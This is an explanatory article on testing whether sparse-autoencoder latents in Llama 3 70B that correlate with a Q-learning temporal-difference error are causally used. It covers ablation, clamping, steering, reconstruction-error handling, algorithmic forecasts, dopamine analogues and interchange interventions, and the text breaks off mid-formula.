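# Intervening on sparse-autoencoder latents that match an algorithm's variables

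## Sparse autoencoders, reference algorithms and the edits used to test them

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one to split that activity into many candidate features, or latents. In large language models, some of these latents rise and fall with a quantity from a known algorithm. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2025) reports one such latent in Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. While the model played a simple game for points, the latent followed the prediction error of a standard algorithm from reinforcement learning, the study of learning by trial and error from rewards. The natural next step is to change the latent while the model runs and see whether its play changes as the algorithm implies.

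### Tokens, blocks and the residual stream

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. A transformer model keeps a long list of numbers for each token and passes it through a stack of blocks. Each block computes something from that list and the lists of earlier tokens, then adds the result back in. This running list is called the residual stream. Llama 3 70B has 80 blocks, and its stream has 8,192 numbers per token. The later blocks receive the first 34 blocks' results for a token through this list, so changing it at block 34 can affect any later computation, including the prediction of the next token. The list at one token and one block is the activation vector, $x$.

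Single entries of $x$ are hard to interpret. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than its activations have entries by giving each feature its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap slightly. On that view, a quantity like a prediction error lies along some direction that mixes thousands of entries, and researchers have to find that direction.

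### The sparse autoencoder

The autoencoder has two halves. Its encoder turns $x$ into a new list of latent activations, most of them zero. For latent $i$ the usual formula is

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

where $w_i$ is a set of learned weights, $b_i$ is a learned offset, and ReLU turns any negative number into zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i.$$

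Here $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction, a vector that stays the same on every token while the activation $f_i$ varies, and $b$ is a constant. The rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. It is never perfect, and the part it misses is the reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$. An activation vector is therefore always, exactly,

$$x = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i + e.$$

Training adjusts the weights to make a loss small. In its common form the loss is

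$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared length of the error. The second is a sparsity penalty proportional to the sum of the latents' activations. Shu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the autoencoder could copy its input without separating anything. If $\lambda$ is too large, the autoencoder discards information.

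Research groups vary the penalty. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) multiply each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction, so the autoencoder can't reduce the penalty by using smaller activations and longer directions. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) study models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. They drop the penalty and keep only the largest activations in each batch, on average 64 per example. The edits below are the same in each case because they need only the latent activations and the decoder directions.

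The autoencoders vary more in size. The largest that Templeton and colleagues trained on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, so up to 35% could be in $e$. Demircan and colleagues trained far smaller autoencoders, a separate one for each block and each task. For the game, they used 16,384 latents per block, twice the width of the stream, and 18,000 recorded vectors. Only a few dozen latents ended up active. Such specialised autoencoders suit a search for one variable in one game, but Demircan and colleagues list as a limitation that they would not work for arbitrary tasks.

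A toy case makes the sum concrete. Shrink the stream to three numbers, $x = (3, 2, 0.5)$, and the autoencoder to two latents, with $b = 0$. Let the decoder directions be $d_1 = (1, 0, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, and suppose the encoder gives both latents an activation of 2. Then

$$\hat{x} = 2\,(1, 0, 0) + 2\,(0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3.2, 1.6, 0), \qquad e = (-0.2, 0.4, 0.5).$$

The squared length of the error is about 3% of that of $x$, so the reconstruction looks good. But the error contains the entire third coordinate of $x$, because neither decoder direction has a component in that coordinate.

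### Q-learning and the TD error

A reference algorithm is an explicit procedure that researchers run on the same task data as the model, to produce quantities for comparison. The Llama experiments use Q-learning, which keeps a table with one number, $Q(s, a)$, for every state $s$ and action $a$ available there. This number estimates how much reward will follow, now and later, if the learner takes $a$ in $s$ and chooses the best-valued action from then on.

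After each step the algorithm compares its old estimate with what happened. The difference is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a).$$

The reward just received is $r$. The state the learner has landed in is $s'$, and $\max_{a'} Q(s', a')$ is the value of the best action there. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts against immediate reward. The last term is the value the learner expected before it acted. At the end of an episode no next state exists, and the middle term drops out. The algorithm then moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new evidence:

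$$Q(s, a) \leftarrow Q(s, a) + \alpha\,\delta,$$

where the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how large a part.

In the game that Demircan and colleagues gave to Llama, a first choice between Left and Right leads to one of two states, each labelled by a fruit, and gives no points. A second choice gives points and ends the episode. Suppose the learner assigns a value of 2 to going Right at the start, goes Right, and reaches a fruit where the best action is worth 5. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the TD error is $0 + 4.95 - 2 = 2.95$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the value of going Right rises from 2 to 2.295. The learner has received no points, but the state it reached is worth more than it expected. A signal that only tracked points would stay flat at this step, so a jump here is better evidence that the signal tracks TD error than a jump when the learner receives points.

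Demircan and colleagues used these same values of $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ but changed the textbook algorithm by averaging the TD error over the last four transitions. They reasoned that a transformer has the whole history of the game in its prompt and can easily draw on several episodes at once. They chose four because it fitted both Llama's choices and its internal representations well. This is a sensible way to model behaviour, but it means that they had already fitted the algorithm somewhat to Llama before comparing the two.

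### Matching a latent to a variable

To find matching latents, the researchers had Llama play the game in 100 separate runs of 30 episodes, with random actions in the first seven episodes to help it explore. They presented the game as text, in sentences such as "You pick Left", and recorded the residual stream at the word "pick", just before each action. They then ran the Q-learning algorithm on the same states, actions and rewards to get a TD error and a set of values for every step. Finally, they correlated the activations of every latent in every block with the algorithm's variables and kept the latent with the highest correlation.

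The latent that best matched the TD error was in block 34, with a correlation of $r = 0.58$. Since $r^2 \approx 0.34$, a linear fit on the latent's activation accounts for about a third of the variation in the TD error. This estimate may be somewhat too high, because picking the highest correlation among many candidates favors latents that matched partly by chance.

Correlation also ignores scale and offset. A ReLU can't output the negative values that a TD error takes when outcomes are worse than expected. A latent could therefore correlate well with the TD error but be zero whenever the error is negative, or have an intermediate value when the error is zero. Because an activation of zero need not represent a TD error of zero, anyone who sets a latent to zero should check which TD errors that activation corresponds to.

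### Ways to edit a latent

Changing the activation of latent $i$ from $f_i$ to $f_i'$ adds $(f_i' - f_i)\,d_i$ to the activation vector. Ablation, clamping and scaling differ only in how $f_i'$ is chosen. Steering skips the encoder and adds a multiple of the decoder direction regardless of the latent's activation. The last column of the table applies each edit to latent 1 of the toy case, where $x = (3, 2, 0.5)$, $f_1 = 2$, and the latent's average activation over some set of recorded tokens is 0.5.

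| Edit | New activation | Vector added to $x$ | Toy result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-ablation | $0$ | $-f_i\, d_i$ | $(1, 2, 0.5)$ |
| Mean-ablation | $\bar{f}_i$, the latent's average | $(\bar{f}_i - f_i)\, d_i$ | $(1.5, 2, 0.5)$ |
| Clamping at $c = -10$ | $c$ | $(c - f_i)\, d_i$ | $(-9, 2, 0.5)$ |
| Scaling by $k = -10$ | $k f_i$ | $(k - 1) f_i\, d_i$ | $(-19, 2, 0.5)$ |
| Steering with $s = -10$ | not set | $s\, d_i$ | $(-7, 2, 0.5)$ |

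The last three rows all use the number −10 but give three different results. The differences are larger on a token where the latent is inactive ($f_i = 0$). There, zero-ablation and scaling by any factor change nothing, clamping and steering still move the activation vector, and mean-ablation sets the latent to its average.

This distinction matters for the Llama experiment. In the conference version of their paper, Demircan and colleagues report scaling the latent by −10 for one of their tests, but the preprint (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) describes the operation as clamping, also with −10. Under the definitions above, these are different interventions, since scaling reverses and enlarges the latent's value while clamping replaces it with a constant. Their main test avoids the ambiguity because it sets the latent to zero. They call this a lesion, a neuroscience term for what interpretability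 researchers call zero-ablation.

Templeton and colleagues allowed negative values when clamping latents, although the encoder never produces them, because a negative activation subtracts a multiple of the decoder direction. They measured clamps in units of the latent's highest activation in the training data and mostly tried values between −10 and 10. They usually had to leave the observed range to get interesting results, and guessed that this was because related latents normally activate together, so changing one alone does little. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated forever. An edit strong enough to show an effect may therefore put the network into a state that no ordinary text produces, and a failure in that state is weak evidence about what the latent does in normal use.

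Steering doesn't require an encoder, and the direction added to the residual stream doesn't have to come from an autoencoder. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, subtract the average activation on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it, and add a multiple of the difference to the stream. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) adds a multiple of a latent's decoder direction instead.

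Researchers also must choose where in the text to apply an edit. Templeton and colleagues clamped a latent at every token, whereas Demircan and colleagues intervened before each choice. Editing every token can disturb how the model reads the rules of the game as well as how it chooses, so edits made before each choice are easier to connect to a decision.

### Keeping or discarding the reconstruction error

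The formulas so far leave $e$ alone. Not every experiment does. Some researchers edit the latents, run the decoder, and put the edited reconstruction in the place of the original vector:

$$x' = \hat{x}' = b + \sum_i f_i'\, d_i.$$

Demircan and colleagues did this at block 34, and *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes clamping the same way. This method removes the reconstruction error from the residual stream, along with whatever the edit removed.

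The alternative is to add only the change in the reconstruction. Jin and colleagues write it as

$$x' = x + \hat{x}' - \hat{x}.$$

Since $x - \hat{x} = e$, this equals $\hat{x}' + e$, the edited reconstruction plus the original error. Templeton and colleagues had arrived at the same edit by splitting the stream into reconstruction and error and changing only the reconstruction. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) adopts their procedure.

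In the toy case, zero-ablating latent 1 turns the reconstruction from $(3.2, 1.6, 0)$ into $(1.2, 1.6, 0)$. The two methods then give

- $(1.2, 1.6, 0)$ if the edited reconstruction replaces the activation, a total change of $(-1.8, -0.4, -0.5)$;
- $(1, 2, 0.5)$ if the edit keeps the reconstruction error, a total change of $(-2, 0, 0)$.

Only the second change is entirely along the direction of latent 1. The replacement also shifts the second coordinate and sets the third to zero, and neither of these changes is related to that latent. If a later block depends on the third coordinate, the model's behaviour will change, and the experimenter may wrongly attribute this to latent 1.

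A quick check is to run both edits without changing any latent. The edit that keeps the error then returns $x$ exactly, while the replacement returns $(3.2, 1.6, 0)$. Jin and colleagues ran this check on OpenVLA, a robot-control model. At layer 31, the replacement cut the success rate from 68.0% to 34.8% with no latent changed, although the autoencoder explained 99.5% of the variance there. Comparing an edited model with an untouched one can therefore mix the effect of changing the latent with the effect of the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

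### Readable and used

The latent already tracks the TD error, but intervening on it helps test whether the model uses that quantity. The correlation shows that an observer with access to the residual stream could read the TD error from it, but the model's later blocks may not do so. Templeton and colleagues point out that, in general, a latent could respond consistently to something and still have no function.

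In the game, the points appear in the prompt as plain text, and a large payout tends to produce a large TD error. A latent that responds to big numbers would therefore correlate with the TD error to some degree even if Llama chose its moves by looking up the best episode so far and repeating it. In that case, deleting the latent should not change Llama's choices. If Llama relied on the latent to learn which moves are good, deleting it should make Llama play worse in a particular way, because Q-learning without its error signal stops revising its values. The experiments that follow all test whether the model's behaviour depends on the matched latent in the way the algorithm's behaviour depends on the matched variable.

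## Deriving what the algorithm predicts for each edit

If a latent carries the TD error, researchers should be able to predict how changing it will affect the model's choices before they edit the model. They run the reference algorithm twice on the same episodes, once normally and once with its TD error changed in the way they plan to change the latent. The difference between the two sets of choices is the prediction. If the model's choices shift by a very different amount, or in the wrong direction, that is evidence against the claim that the latent carries the TD error.

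### A game with two options

Suppose a learner chooses between L and R, receives its points at once, and the episode ends. With no next state, the TD error is just $\delta = r - Q$, the points received minus the points expected. Both values start at 0 and the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.5. The algorithm also needs a rule for turning values into choices. A common one is softmax, which for two options is

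$$P(L) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(Q(L) - Q(R))}}.$$

The inverse temperature $\beta$ sets how strongly the learner's choice depends on the values. At $\beta = 0$ the learner picks either option with equal probability, and at a very high $\beta$ it nearly always picks the option with the higher value. Here $\beta = 3$.

The learner picks L twice and receives 1 point each time. The value of L starts at 0, so the first error is 1 and the value rises to 0.5. The second error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the value rises to 0.75. The probability of picking L next is $1/(1 + e^{-2.25})$, or about 0.90. The table shows the results of repeating this calculation with the error edited before each update.

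| Edit to the error | Errors after the edit | Final value of L | Probability of L |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Set to 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Halved | 0.5, 0.375 | 0.4375 | 0.79 |
| Sign flipped | −1, −1.5 | −1.25 | 0.02 |
| Clamped at +1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0.95 |

In the sign-flipped row, the first payment lowers the value of L to −0.5. The second payment then exceeds the learner's prediction by 1.5, and the flip turns this larger surprise into a larger drop in value. As a result, the learner avoids L more each time it pays.

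Multiplying the error by a factor $k$ has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by $k$. After $n$ payments of 1, the value of L is

$$Q_n(L) = 1 - (1 - \alpha k)^n,$$

which gives a forecast for any strength of edit. The forecast also depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which researchers have to estimate from the model's unedited play. They should then leave both numbers alone. Someone who refits them after the edit can make the algorithm match a wide range of results, since a drop from 0.90 to 0.79 could equally come from a lower $\beta$.

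### Ruling out general damage

Zero-ablation tests necessity, meaning whether the model needs the latent to play well. It is the weakest of the available tests because the algorithm predicts a fall from 0.90 to 0.50, and a model that can no longer process the game would also pick at random and end up near 0.50.

A damaged model might not pick at random. Demircan and colleagues mention that pretrained language models tend to repeat themselves. A model that could only repeat would keep picking L, because L is the choice in the transcript, and its score would look like an undamaged model's. It is safer to have the learner pick L and R equally often, with only one of them rewarded, and to swap the rewarded option in half of the games.

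Dose-response is a better test. The researcher scales the latent by several factors and compares the whole curve with the forecast. For factors of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the formula gives probabilities of 0.50, 0.67, 0.79, 0.86 and 0.90. This still leaves room for damage, because a larger edit usually does more harm. If damage makes the model pick at random on some fraction $d$ of its choices, then

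$$P(L) = (1 - d) \times 0.90 + d \times 0.50,$$

and $d \approx 0.29$ produces the 0.79 that the algorithm predicts for halving. Factors above 1 are more informative. Doubling the error should speed up learning and raise the probability to 0.95, and damage has no obvious way of making the model learn faster.

The sign flip tests the direction of the effect. The algorithm predicts that the probability of L will be 0.02, while the formula for damage keeps it at 0.50 or above for any $d$. A model that comes to avoid whichever option pays has still read the payments and remembered which option they belonged to, so it can't be badly damaged. Reversal therefore counts heavily against general damage, though it doesn't single out Q-learning, because some rival algorithms also predict it.

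### Negative errors and the zero point

The forecasts so far assume that the latent's activation equals the error. Behind a ReLU it can't, since some errors are negative.

The latent may carry only good surprises, $f = \max(0, \delta)$, while something else in the network carries the bad ones. Ablating it should then stop the model from learning that an option gives a reward, but not from learning that it has stopped giving one. Suppose L has a value of 1 and then gives no reward. The error is −1, the value drops to 0.5, and the probability of L drops from 0.95 to 0.82. Ablating the latent should leave that drop intact if it carries only good surprises, but should keep the probability at 0.95 if it carries the full error.

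The sign flip also becomes harder to interpret, because it gives the latent a negative activation and nobody knows in advance how the later blocks will respond. If they treat it as a bad surprise, the forecast of 0.02 stands. If they ignore anything below zero, the flip should have the same effect as an ablation and give 0.50. A failure to reverse is therefore weaker evidence against the claim than a reversal is for it.

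The other possibility is that the activation includes an offset, for example $f = 2 + \delta$. This activation correlates perfectly with the error and can represent errors down to −2 without going negative. But an activation of 0 means an error of −2, which is a severe disappointment, and an activation of 2 means no surprise. The same edits therefore lead to very different forecasts.

| Edit to the latent | $P(L)$ if $f = \delta$ | $P(L)$ if $f = 2 + \delta$ |
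|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Zero-ablation | 0.50 | 0.002 |
| Halving | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Sign flip | 0.02 | below 0.001 |
| Clamping at +1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

An experimenter who overlooked the offset would expect the clamp at +1 to make L more attractive. The model would avoid L instead, which would look like a refutation even though the latent behaved exactly as a TD error should.

Dopamine neurons pose a similar problem. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes how most of these neurons fire more when a reward is better than predicted, fire at their usual rate when it matches the prediction, and briefly fire less when it is worse. The usual rate therefore means "no error". When experimenters suppress the neurons with light, animals avoid the place where it happened, as if the outcome there had been worse than predicted.

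Mean-ablation is usually a better match to "no surprise", because good and bad surprises roughly cancel over a long stretch of play, but the average has to come from such a stretch. In the two-payment example the errors are 1 and 0.5, so the average activation over those two steps is 2.75, which represents an error of 0.75. Two updates with an error of 0.75 bring the value of L to 0.75, the same value it reached without the edit. Because the edit has no effect, the researcher might conclude that the model doesn't use the latent.

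A more careful method is to fit a line to the latent's activation against the algorithm's error and read off the activation at an error of zero. Call it $f_0$. Setting the latent to $f_0$ then removes the surprise, and scaling around that point,

$$f' = f_0 + k\,(f - f_0),$$

halves or reverses the error as intended. With an offset of 2, a flipped error of −1 becomes an activation of 1, which the encoder can produce. This method gets around the ReLU as well, provided that the latent really does vary with bad surprises and doesn't just sit at zero.

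### Which tokens to edit

Q-learning does not use an episode again after updating its table, whereas a transformer uses the whole transcript at every choice. What "setting the error to zero" means therefore depends on where in the transcript the researcher does it.

If the edit covers the tokens that carry both past errors, neither payment should change the values, and the probability of L should be 0.50. If it covers only the latest error, the first update still happens and the predicted probability is 0.82. If the edit is made only at the choice, after both updates, the algorithm predicts no change, because softmax uses the values, not the errors. A shift in this case would suggest that the latent affects the choice directly, which a learning signal would not do.

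These cases are easy to confuse in practice. In the Llama experiment, the researchers edited the model before each choice, at a token that can carry the last error and also directly affects the next action. Editing only the earlier tokens of this kind, and not the final one, would separate an effect on learning from an effect on choosing. Whether an edit persists also depends on the software. An edit made at the first choice is still in place at the tenth if the software stores the results for earlier tokens, but if it reprocesses the whole prompt each time, the researcher has to apply the edit again.

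An edit to the output of block 34 at one token reaches later tokens only through block 35 and above, so it can't change what block 34 computes later in the same text. But in Q-learning, each edited update changes the next error, which is why the halved errors in the first table were 0.5 and 0.375 rather than 0.5 and 0.25. As long as the text stays the same, a latent in block 34 can't adjust this way, and its activation after the second payment, before the edit, still represents an error of 0.5 regardless of what happened to the first update.

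The forecasts for a single-block edit on a fixed transcript therefore differ slightly. Halving should give 0.75 instead of 0.79, and flipping the sign should give 0.10 instead of 0.02. The forecasts for zeroing the error and clamping it at +1 stay the same. Once the edited model plays its own moves, the text changes, and later activations change with it. Replaying a fixed transcript gives the cleaner forecast, though free play is closer to what people usually mean by behaviour.

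### Adding an error where none would arise

In the example, clamping the error at +1 raised the probability of L only from 0.90 to 0.95, because the learner's errors were already positive. If L instead gives no reward, the errors are 0 and the unedited learner stays at 0.50, while a learner with its error clamped at +1 still reaches 0.95. This test is hard to pass by accident, because the edit has to create a preference that the rewards don't explain.

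Neuroscientists had already faced the same question about dopamine. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* recounts that in the 1990s Schultz, Dayan and Montague found a close match between TD errors and the firing of 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons recorded in monkeys. This was a correlation, like the match between a latent and the TD error. To test whether the signal causes learning, Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) added an error in a situation that normally has none, in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*.

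They used a procedure called blocking. A rat first learns that a sound predicts sugar water. Then a light comes on together with the sound, and the same sugar water follows. The rat learns little about the light, because the sound already predicts the reward. In the standard theory, the cues present on a trial share one error,

$$\delta = r - (V_{\text{sound}} + V_{\text{light}}).$$

With a reward of 1 and a sound already worth 1, the error is 0 and the light's value stays at 0. If an experimenter adds 1 to the error and the learning rate is 0.5, the light's value rises to 0.5 after one pairing. The theory therefore predicts that rats will learn about the light if their dopamine neurons fire when an expected reward arrives.

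Steinberg and colleagues first checked that blocking worked in their set-up. Rats that had heard the same sound throughout training responded less to the light cue than rats for which the accompanying sound was new. They then trained three further groups of nine or ten rats on the blocking schedule, with 14 or 15 days of the sound alone and four days of the sound and light cue together. In the main group, a virus had made the dopamine neurons sensitive to light, and an optical fibre delivered a one-second train of flashes each time the rat received sugar water during those four days. A second group received the same stimulation between trials, when no cue or reward was present. A third group received the flashes at the same time as the main group but lacked the gene that makes the neurons respond to them.

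A day later, the researchers showed every rat the light alone, with no sugar water and no stimulation, and measured how much more time it spent at the reward port than it had just before the light came on. On the first trial, the main group spent clearly more time there than either control group. This advantage faded quickly, and averaged over all three test trials, the difference between the groups was only a trend ($p = 0.055$). Some fading is natural because the rats were no longer receiving a reward, but the evidence from the blocking experiment rests mostly on one trial per rat.

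A second experiment also supports the result. When the researchers replaced the expected sugar water with plain water, or withheld it, control rats soon stopped responding to the cue. Rats whose dopamine neurons were stimulated when the reward was due responded more than controls, and some of the difference remained the next day without stimulation. The stimulated rats still responded less than they had originally, perhaps because the stimulation only partly cancelled the natural dip in firing.

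The researchers also addressed two simpler explanations. Rats showed no extra liking for a flavor they had drunk during stimulation, which is evidence against the stimulation having made the sugar water itself more valuable. They also didn't spend more time at the port before the cue, as they should have if they had come to like the port as a place.

This design carries over to latents fairly directly. The experimenter picks a step where the algorithm's error is zero, raises the latent there, and checks whether the model later prefers the action that preceded the edit. To match the group stimulated between trials, the experimenter raises the latent by the same amount at tokens unrelated to any outcome.

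Later work on dopamine suggests caution in interpreting such a result. In the three experiments of *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, rats received dopamine stimulation while learning which events follow which, with and without rewards. The stimulation led them to associate the cues before it with the events that came next, but those cues didn't gain value of their own. Q-learning predicts a different kind of learning, in which an action or cue becomes worth more. A forecast should therefore specify both whether the model will learn from the added error and what it will learn.

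### Swapping activations between two games

The strongest of these tests is the interchange intervention. The researcher runs the model on two inputs and copies the latent's activation from one run into the other, rather than choosing a value for it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the idea with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third. For the input (1, 2, 3), it outputs 6. The researcher then replaces the internal activity that supposedly holds the first sum with the corresponding activity from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Random damage would hardly ever produce 12, and the hypothesis has to pass the same check for every pair of inputs.

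For example, in the two-option game, suppose L pays 1 and then 1 in the base game, and 1 and then 0 in the source game, which supplies the new activation. The second errors are 0.5 and −0.5, and the probabilities of L are 0.90 and 0.68, respectively. Copying the second error from the source into the base should lower the base game's probability of L to 0.68, although its text still shows a payment. Copying the base's second error into the source should raise the source game's probability to 0.90.

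This largely solves the problem of the zero point. The model produced the new activation itself and the algorithm gives the matching error, so nobody needs to know which activation stands for an error of zero. The activation also stays within its normal range. Its combination with the rest of the vector may still be unusual, since the model has never processed a payment of 1 together with the error of a missed payment.

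Researchers score these swaps with interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps after which the model and the algorithm give the same output. This score can show that a model doesn't fully follow the algorithm even when it answers every input correctly. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a small network with two true-or-false inputs. The network is correct on all four input combinations, but its interchange intervention accuracy is only 81.25%. The algorithm has two intermediate variables, each tested on the 16 ordered pairs of these combinations, and 6 of the 32 swaps gave the wrong output.

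A latent that does nothing can also get a high score. Many swaps don't change the algorithm's output, and the latent will pass all of those if the model and the algorithm agreed to begin with. If only a fifth of the swaps should change the choice, such a latent can score 80%. Geiger and colleagues therefore pay special attention to "impactful pairs", for which the algorithm's output changes. The swap from 0.90 to 0.68 is not impactful if the score records only the preferred option, because L is ahead both times.

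They applied the method to two networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One was based on BERT, an early Google transformer, and was right on 88.5% of the test items. The other, an older kind of recurrent network, was right on 46%. For each variable of a logical algorithm and each candidate location, they ran swaps on a million ordered pairs of examples. BERT followed the algorithm on sizeable subsets of the examples, and the weaker network on much smaller ones. They also trained small classifiers, called probes, to read a variable off the network's activity. For the variable they examined most closely, the relation between the two sentences' object phrases, the probes succeeded at nearly every location while swaps worked at only a few, which is direct evidence that a network can contain readable information in many places where it doesn't use it.

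A model will never match a choice probability of 0.68 exactly, so the score has to be finer than "same output or not". *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out a framework that allows for this. The researcher picks a measure of similarity between the two outcomes, a distribution of edits to try, and a statistic to summarize the results. For the two-option game, this could be the average gap between the model's probability and the algorithm's, over swaps drawn at random from recorded games. The choice of swaps matters as much as the measure, because any latent will score well on easy pairs.

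A variable may also be spread over many units, so that no single latent carries all of it. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) extends the swap to this case by rotating the activation space and then swapping the vector's components along some of the new axes. These axes are at right angles, so swapping one component leaves the others unchanged. The decoder directions of a sparse autoencoder usually overlap, as the two in the toy case did, so a swap along one of them can also change the activations that the encoder computes for neighbouring latents. If swapping a single latent produces only part of the predicted change, the latent may hold only part of the variable, or the algorithm may be only roughly right, and the score alone isn't enough to determine which.

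## Prediction-error latents in Llama 3 70B

Demircan and colleagues ablated TD latents in three tasks. In the Two-Step Task, the fruit game from the earlier sections, Llama picked its own moves. In the Grid World, it predicted the moves of another learner searching for a goal. In the graph task, it predicted the next word in a long list of nouns, with no rewards. Each task had its own autoencoders and version of the reference algorithm.

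| | Two-Step Task | Grid World | Graph task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 100 runs of 30 episodes | 50 runs, first 320 observations of each | 20 runs of 401 words |
| Latents per autoencoder | 16,384 | 16,384 | 8,192 |
| Reference error averaged over | last 4 transitions | all transitions so far | all transitions so far |
| Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Latents set to zero | 1, in block 34 | 4, in different blocks from 40 on | 1, in block 64 |
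| Control ablation | least-correlated latent in block 34 | least-correlated latents in the same blocks | none reported |

### How well Q-learning describes Llama's play

In the standard version of the Two-Step Task, the rewards and the fruits stay the same throughout a run. The first move never earns a reward, so a good player must learn which fruit leads to the largest reward and then which first move leads to that fruit. Llama 3 70B scored clearly above chance and often found the best pair of moves. Llama 3 8B scored roughly at chance.

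Demircan and colleagues compared three models of Llama's choices: Q-learning, a "myopic" learner (Q-learning with the discount factor set to 0, so that only immediate points count), and a model that repeated whatever action appeared most often in the same state. They scored each model by its negative log-likelihood, which is the sum of $-\log P$ over the choices, where $P$ is the probability the model gave to the action Llama took. Lower scores are better. Q-learning scored 2,729, the myopic learner 2,864 and the repetition model 5,745. The difference between the first two was significant in a paired test across the 100 runs ($t(99) = -3.40$, $p = 0.001$).

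Guessing would score $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ per choice. The total would be 3,188 if the score covers only the 4,600 choices that Llama made itself, or 4,159 if it covers all 6,000, including the random ones. Q-learning therefore gave Llama's choices a typical probability of 0.55 in the first case or 0.63 in the second. This is better than guessing but leaves a lot of Llama's play unexplained.

Q-learning's margin over the myopic learner has to come mostly from the first moves. The two learners update in the same way on the second move, because the episode ends there and the discount factor plays no part. On the first move, the myopic learner's values stay at 0, so it can only guess. If the two learners predict the second moves equally well, a margin of 135 spread over 2,300 or 3,000 first moves means that Q-learning gave Llama's first moves a typical probability of 0.53 or 0.52, respectively.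 Llama's choices therefore show only a faint sign that value passes back from the fruit to the first move, which is the only place in this game where TD learning differs from plain learning about rewards.

The repetition model was a weak baseline. It scored far worse than guessing, which suggests that it had no adjustable inverse temperature, since any model with one can at least match guessing. The paper itself proposes adding a preference for repetition to Q-learning in future work.

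### The latent's response to surprises

The researchers also recorded Llama in two variants of the game to get more surprises into the autoencoders' training data. The payouts changed mid-run in one variant, and the moves began to lead to different fruits in the other. Three versions with 6,000 choices each would account for the 18,000 recorded vectors.

The researchers plotted the block-34 latent against the TD error for six runs of each version. The latent jumped at about the same moments as the error, including after the changes. The version with swapped fruits is more useful because an unexpected fruit produces a TD error before any points appear. But the comparison was by eye, and the correlation was only 0.58.

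### Ablating the block-34 latent

Setting the TD latent to zero before each choice significantly reduced the points Llama earned and made its choices fit Q-learning less well. Demircan and colleagues plot both effects but don't state the average returns or the new likelihood scores.

A Q-learner without its error signal should earn about what the random policy earned in the first seven episodes. A fall in Llama's return is in the predicted direction, but any zero-ablation could cause the same fall through general damage. The fit to Q-learning doesn't help distinguish these explanations, because the researchers compared the ablated Llama with an intact Q-learner, not with one that lacked an error signal. The result is therefore evidence only that good play depends on something the edit removed.

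The phrase "before each choice" leaves unclear whether the edit also stayed in place at earlier choices. If it didn't, a Q-learner would lose at most its latest prediction error, which should make little difference after 20 episodes. A large drop in return would then suggest that the latent affects the choice itself.

### Scaling the latent by −10

The researchers also multiplied the latent by −10. If an activation of zero stands for an error of zero, this edit changes their learning rate of 0.1 to an effective rate of −1. After one reward of 1 point, the value of the rewarded action drops from 0 to −1. If the same action earns another point, the error is $1 - (-1) = 2$, and the value drops to −3. Under Q-learning, Llama should therefore quickly come to avoid whichever action earns the most points.

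The reported results for this edit concern Llama's internal representations, not its choices. In the later blocks, the latents that best matched the Q-values and the TD error had substantially lower correlations with them than in the unedited model. None of the three tasks includes a reported test of whether an edit moves Llama's choices in the direction the algorithm predicts.

The drop in correlations is hard to interpret for two other reasons. First, the autoencoders for the later blocks were trained on ordinary activations, and setting a latent to −10 times its normal value produces activations unlike any of those. Some of the drop may come from these autoencoders encoding unfamiliar input badly. Second, if the later blocks carried forward a reversed error signal, their latents should correlate negatively with the true error. A search for the highest positive correlation could miss this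 and give a similar result whether the edit had reversed the signal or destroyed it.

### The least-correlated latent as a control

As a control, Demircan and colleagues ablated the latent in block 34 with the lowest correlation with the TD error. This did not make Llama's choices less likely under Q-learning. They do not report how it affected the points that Llama earned.

A control latent should receive a comparable edit, and a latent with a very low correlation may hardly ever be active. Suppose a latent is active on a fraction $p$ of the choices, always at the same strength, and the TD error on those choices is on average $m$ standard deviations above its mean. Its correlation with the TD error is then

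$$r = m\,\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

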